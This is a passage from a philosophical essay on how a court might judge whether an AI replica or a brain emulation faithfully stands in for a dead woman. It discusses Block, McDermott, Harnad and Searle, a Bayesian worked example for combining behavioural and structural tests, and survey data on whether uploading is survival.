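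Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a *definition* of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That is a fair answer to someone who holds the definition, but it is little help to a judge who has a real candidate and wants to know what is probably inside it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to accommodate both the philosophers' view that passing the test cannot guarantee intelligence and the strong intuition that a machine that passes is intelligent. He asks for statistical evidence instead of logical proof, which is also all that a judge can hope for.

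A small version of the machine is possible, though. A company could write 500 answers to the questions the woman's daughter is most likely to ask. Block suggests that a modest store of conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions. Follow-up questions are the best defence, because every extra exchange multiplies the number of replies the company would have had to prepare.

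Block's verdict on the stored list doesn't automatically apply to the replica as a whole, because a language model composes answers to questions that nobody anticipated.

#### Could the table be Aunt Bertha?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether such a table would really lack intelligence. Suppose someone had an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha. A program could run the model on every possible hour of typed input and store its replies in a table. The table would be an "optimised" version of the model, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the model with beliefs and intentions should credit the table with them too. The table would be just as intelligent as the model, but its replies would run out after an hour.

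McDermott's argument shifts attention from the search program to where the table's entries came from, which seems the right focus for a judge. A table made up by a team of comedy writers and a table computed from the woman's own brain could give her daughter the same answers, but only the second table's answers would come from her. It is less clear that looking up the result of a thought amounts to having the thought, and McDermott leaves aside whether the table would feel anything.

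He also points out that the table works only if the test has a fixed length and the interrogators can't compare notes, since it may give identical replies to two people who type the same things. But a faithful emulation restarted from the same saved state would do that too, unless the technicians added some noise, so identical replies may not distinguish the table from an emulation.

McDermott doubted that anyone would ever simulate a particular person well enough to fool close friends. Replicas have since fooled friends in short chats, though friends judged the real people genuine more often than the replicas.

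#### Block's doubts about emulations

People who prefer the emulation can't simply cite Block for support. He also considers a machine that simulates someone by calculating the changing states of all her neurons, and he suspects that it wouldn't be thinking either. To make this plausible, he replaces the computer with a tiny person who controls a robot, reads only Chinese and has a manual describing her psychology. When asked in English for her favourite philosopher, he works out that she would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

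Block admits that this is only part of an argument. In a footnote he allows that some systems of this general kind are intelligent, and says that the unintelligent ones are those whose states don't have the same causal relations as our mental states. An emulation in the 2008 roadmap's sense is meant to reproduce the brain's causal relations, so it might satisfy him. His stored list example gives the judge a reason to look inside a candidate, but it doesn't show that the right workings in software would be enough.

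### Shared causes and new situations

Even a judge with no opinion on the philosophical thought experiments about intelligence and understanding has a practical reason to care about structure, because two candidates can agree on every question in a test and differ on the first one outside it, like the multiplication card and the calculator.

Every test covers a limited number of situations, and a judge who accepts a candidate is assuming it will match the person in the rest. Suppose the emulation refuses to lend money to the nephew because of the same memories and the same dislike of being asked that made the woman refuse. That is some reason to expect it to respond as she would when a grandson asks with a different story. The replica may have refused because a letter mentioned the nephew, or because most women of her background would refuse, and neither helps much in predicting whether it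 would respond to the grandson as she would. A replica can also match hundreds of ordinary answers and differ on the few decisions that matter most.

This argument supports the emulation only as far as the causes are shared. If the technicians checked only how it sees and moves, they have shown little about how it will treat the grandson. Ideally they would check the parts of the brain involved in such a decision, but nobody can yet list which neurons a person uses to forgive a relative.

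### Harnad's levels

The judge can use tests that demand more than a chat but less than a complete map of the brain. Harnad ranks Turing tests by how much the candidate has to match. His levels concern human minds in general, and the last column adapts them to the woman.

| Level | What the candidate must match | What it could mean in her case |
|---|---|---|
| t1, "toy" | A fragment of human ability | A program that writes her Christmas cards |
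| T2, pen-pal | Everything a person can do in writing, for a lifetime | A replica that keeps up her correspondence for decades |
| T3, robotic | Also everything people do with their bodies in the world | A robot that cooks, quarrels and recognises her friends as she did |
| T4, internal function | Also the workings of the brain, so closely that parts could be exchanged | A synthetic brain whose pieces would have worked in her head |
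| T5, physical identity | Every physical property, down to the molecules | A living duplicate |

Harnad stops at T3. He thinks T2 is too weak because of John Searle's Chinese room, which Block's tiny reader resembles. Searle imagines following, by hand, the steps of a program that can correspond perfectly in written Chinese. He would do everything the computer does without understanding a word. Harnad takes this to show that a text-only system would not have a mind merely because it ran the right program. A robot escapes the argument because its cameras and limbs do things that nobody can reproduce by following written rules.

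An emulation that runs in a data centre and communicates by keyboard may match her neurons in great detail, but it is still pure computation, the one kind of candidate that Harnad thinks Searle's argument excludes. It also doesn't strictly reach T4, because nobody could transplant a piece of it. A judge who followed Harnad would want the emulation to have a body before spending much time on its neural structure.

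Harnad argues that nothing above T3, a match in behaviour alone, should matter morally. He asks you to imagine learning today that nine friends you have known for 40 years are artificial. Three match humans only in behaviour, three also match in their internal workings, and three match down to the last electron. He asks which of them should lose their civil rights, and expects you to say none.

That is hard to dispute, but the nine friends are asking for less than the woman's candidates are. Each friend has a life of their own, and none claims to be someone who died and left a house. The example supports treating a well-behaved candidate as a person, but not as the particular person it claims to be.

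The friends have also had 40 years to show what they are like, and Harnad insists that a real Turing test lasts a lifetime, but a judge may have only a month. If the judge could watch a candidate for decades, structural evidence would add little about how it behaves. The shorter the observation, the more the judge needs some other reason to expect the agreement to last.

### What each purpose requires

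Behaviour can be enough for predicting what the woman would have wanted. If a replica predicts her medical choices better than her daughter does, including the unusual ones, a doctor can use it without knowing how it works. Block's machine is no objection to this, because a table that held her true answer to every medical question would predict her choices perfectly, and the doctor wouldn't care that it understood nothing. Whether the replica's answers have the same causes as hers becomes important when the doctor's question is unlike any in the test.

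An AI that takes orders from a candidate will meet such questions all the time, and somebody may have chosen them because the candidate gets them wrong. Structural evidence therefore counts for more here. It matters less that people judge one another by behaviour, because they seldom hand over control of their money on that basis and instead ask for a signature or a power of attorney.

If she hoped to survive, behaviour alone can't satisfy her, since it would be no comfort that a stored list of her conversations would go on fooling her family. Structure does better because a scan causally links her brain to the candidate, but whether that link is enough depends on which theory of identity is right. Harnad's reasoning about other minds gives the judge grounds to treat a convincing emulation as conscious, but it doesn't show that the consciousness is hers.

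### Combining the evidence

An invented example shows how much each result should move the judge. Call a candidate faithful if it would decide important matters as the woman would, and suppose that the judge starts with even odds between a faithful candidate and a skilled imitation. In a conversation test, 95% of faithful candidates pass, but so do 80% of skilled imitations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate which passes is faithful is

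0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Passing a test that is hard to fail barely raises the probability that a candidate is faithful. Suppose instead that 95% of faithful candidates pass a structural check and only 5% of imitations do. Passing that check alone raises the probability from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%.

If the two tests go wrong independently of each other, the judge can multiply the odds for each result.

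| Result | Probability that the candidate is faithful |
|---|---|
| Passes both | 95.8% |
| Passes only the structural check | 82.6% |
| Passes only the conversation test | 5.9% |
| Passes neither | 1.3% |

The structural evidence easily outweighs the behavioural evidence here, but only because of the 5% and 80% figures. The weight of either test depends on how often imitations pass it. Passing a conversation test that only 10% of imitations passed would raise even odds to 90%, and a test about private memories that never reached the company's archive might come close to that. A structural check would be worth little if technicians could adjust any model until it passed.

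Repeating a weak test is a poor substitute for using a better one. Even if the conversations were independent, a candidate would need to pass 13 in a row to get above 90%, and about half of faithful candidates would fail at least one. In practice, an imitation that fools one friend will often fool the next, so repetition would add even less.

The starting odds also matter. If companies bring so many imitations to court that only one candidate in ten is faithful, a candidate that passes both tests has just a 71% chance of being faithful.

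Nobody knows the real percentages. Technicians could estimate how often imitations pass by building some, for instance by giving the emulation another person's connectome. Estimating how often faithful candidates pass is harder, because it requires candidates already known to be faithful. Experiments on trained animals are probably the closest available substitute.

#### How sure is sure enough?

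The verdict also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that wrongly accepting a candidate is nine times as costly as wrongly rejecting one. The judge should accept it only if its probability of being faithful is above

9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

At exactly 90%, a one-in-ten chance of the larger loss balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller one. In the example, only a candidate that passes both tests reaches this threshold. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and an emulation that passed only the structural check would reach it too.

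Selling the house might justify a ratio of nine or more. Choosing flowers for a grave wouldn't.

### Recognition for some purposes

Since the standard depends on the decision being made, the verdict can too. Fatherhood, which Kent compares with personal identity, already works this way. A doctor asking about inherited disease wants to know about the biological father, while a school that needs a signature may want a different man, and neither has to decide which of them is the real father.

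A court could likewise let the replica finish the woman's novel and advise her doctors, while a human executor handles her house. It could let the emulation make small, reversible payments, then review this after a year. The court should state the purpose of each permission, because people tend to extend recognition beyond its original purpose. For example, a bank clerk who hears that a court has accepted the candidate may not check what the court accepted it for.

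If she has two faithful copies, limited permissions also avoid the absurd result of letting both spend the same savings. Both can still give evidence about her wishes.

#### When the judge refuses a faithful emulation

A strict bar protects the woman's estate but rejects some candidates that deserved to pass. In the invented example, a faithful emulation passes both tests about 90% of the time. With a bar of 90%, the judge would therefore refuse about one faithful emulation in ten and accept 4% of skilled imitations.

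If the refused emulation is conscious, it remembers buying the house and bringing up the daughter who now says it is a fake. If it is also the woman herself, the court has taken a living person's property and family from her. Even if she died and the emulation is somebody new, it is attached to the same home and family and would suffer from losing them. Harnad observes that wrongly denying that one of his nine friends has feelings would make a real difference to that friend.

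A judge can't determine whether an emulation counts as a particular person by listening to it plead its case, because a replica trained on that person's letters would plead as movingly and perhaps more eloquently.

A judge can refuse to give a candidate the house without deleting the candidate. Harnad, discussing whether to switch off a lifelong pen-pal that turns out to be a computer, says the two possible mistakes have very unequal consequences. If wrongly deleting a faithful emulation is 99 times as bad as needlessly storing an imitation, the judge should keep any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being faithful. Every row of the table above meets that condition.

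A candidate's protection from deletion and other harm should depend on the chance that it has feelings, not on its fidelity. An emulation that resembles nobody in particular might still be able to suffer, and a badly damaged copy of the woman might suffer more than a good one. A refused emulation should be able to ask for another hearing when better tests become available, and somebody has to pay for its computer until then.

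### Would even a faithful emulation be survival?

A broader 2020 follow-up to the 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites included a new question about what would happen to a person if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5% accepted or leaned towards "survival", and the rest gave some other answer.

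Philosophers were more evenly split about the machine that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40.1% in the same survey called that death and 35.2% survival. The difference suggests that many object more to the computer than to the destruction of the original. In line with this, two thirds of those who answered a question about Searle's room said that it doesn't understand Chinese. Psychological views of personal identity, at 44%, were also more popular than the view that people survive uploading, so some philosophers who think that a person goes where her psychology goes probably don't think that her psychology can go into a computer.

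People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. They asked whether an emulation made under the best possible conditions would be a real revival, with continuous experience. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The group is tiny and was recruited partly through a biostasis conference. Its members have good reason to want the answer to be yes, so it is more surprising that almost a quarter of them doubted it.

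Customers are also divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling, understandably, since few people care as much about themselves at eighty as about themselves today.

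Asking the emulation whether it is the original person won't settle the question. One practitioner explained that a faithful emulation of somebody who was enthusiastic about uploading will be enthusiastic too, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic will probably be dismayed to learn what it is. The answer reflects what the original believed, so it can serve as a small test of fidelity. If the woman always said that an upload would be a stranger with her memories, and the emulation happily says that it is her, the judge should ask what changed its mind. Waking up in a computer might have done so, but a technician might also have altered the emulation to make it satisfied with the result.
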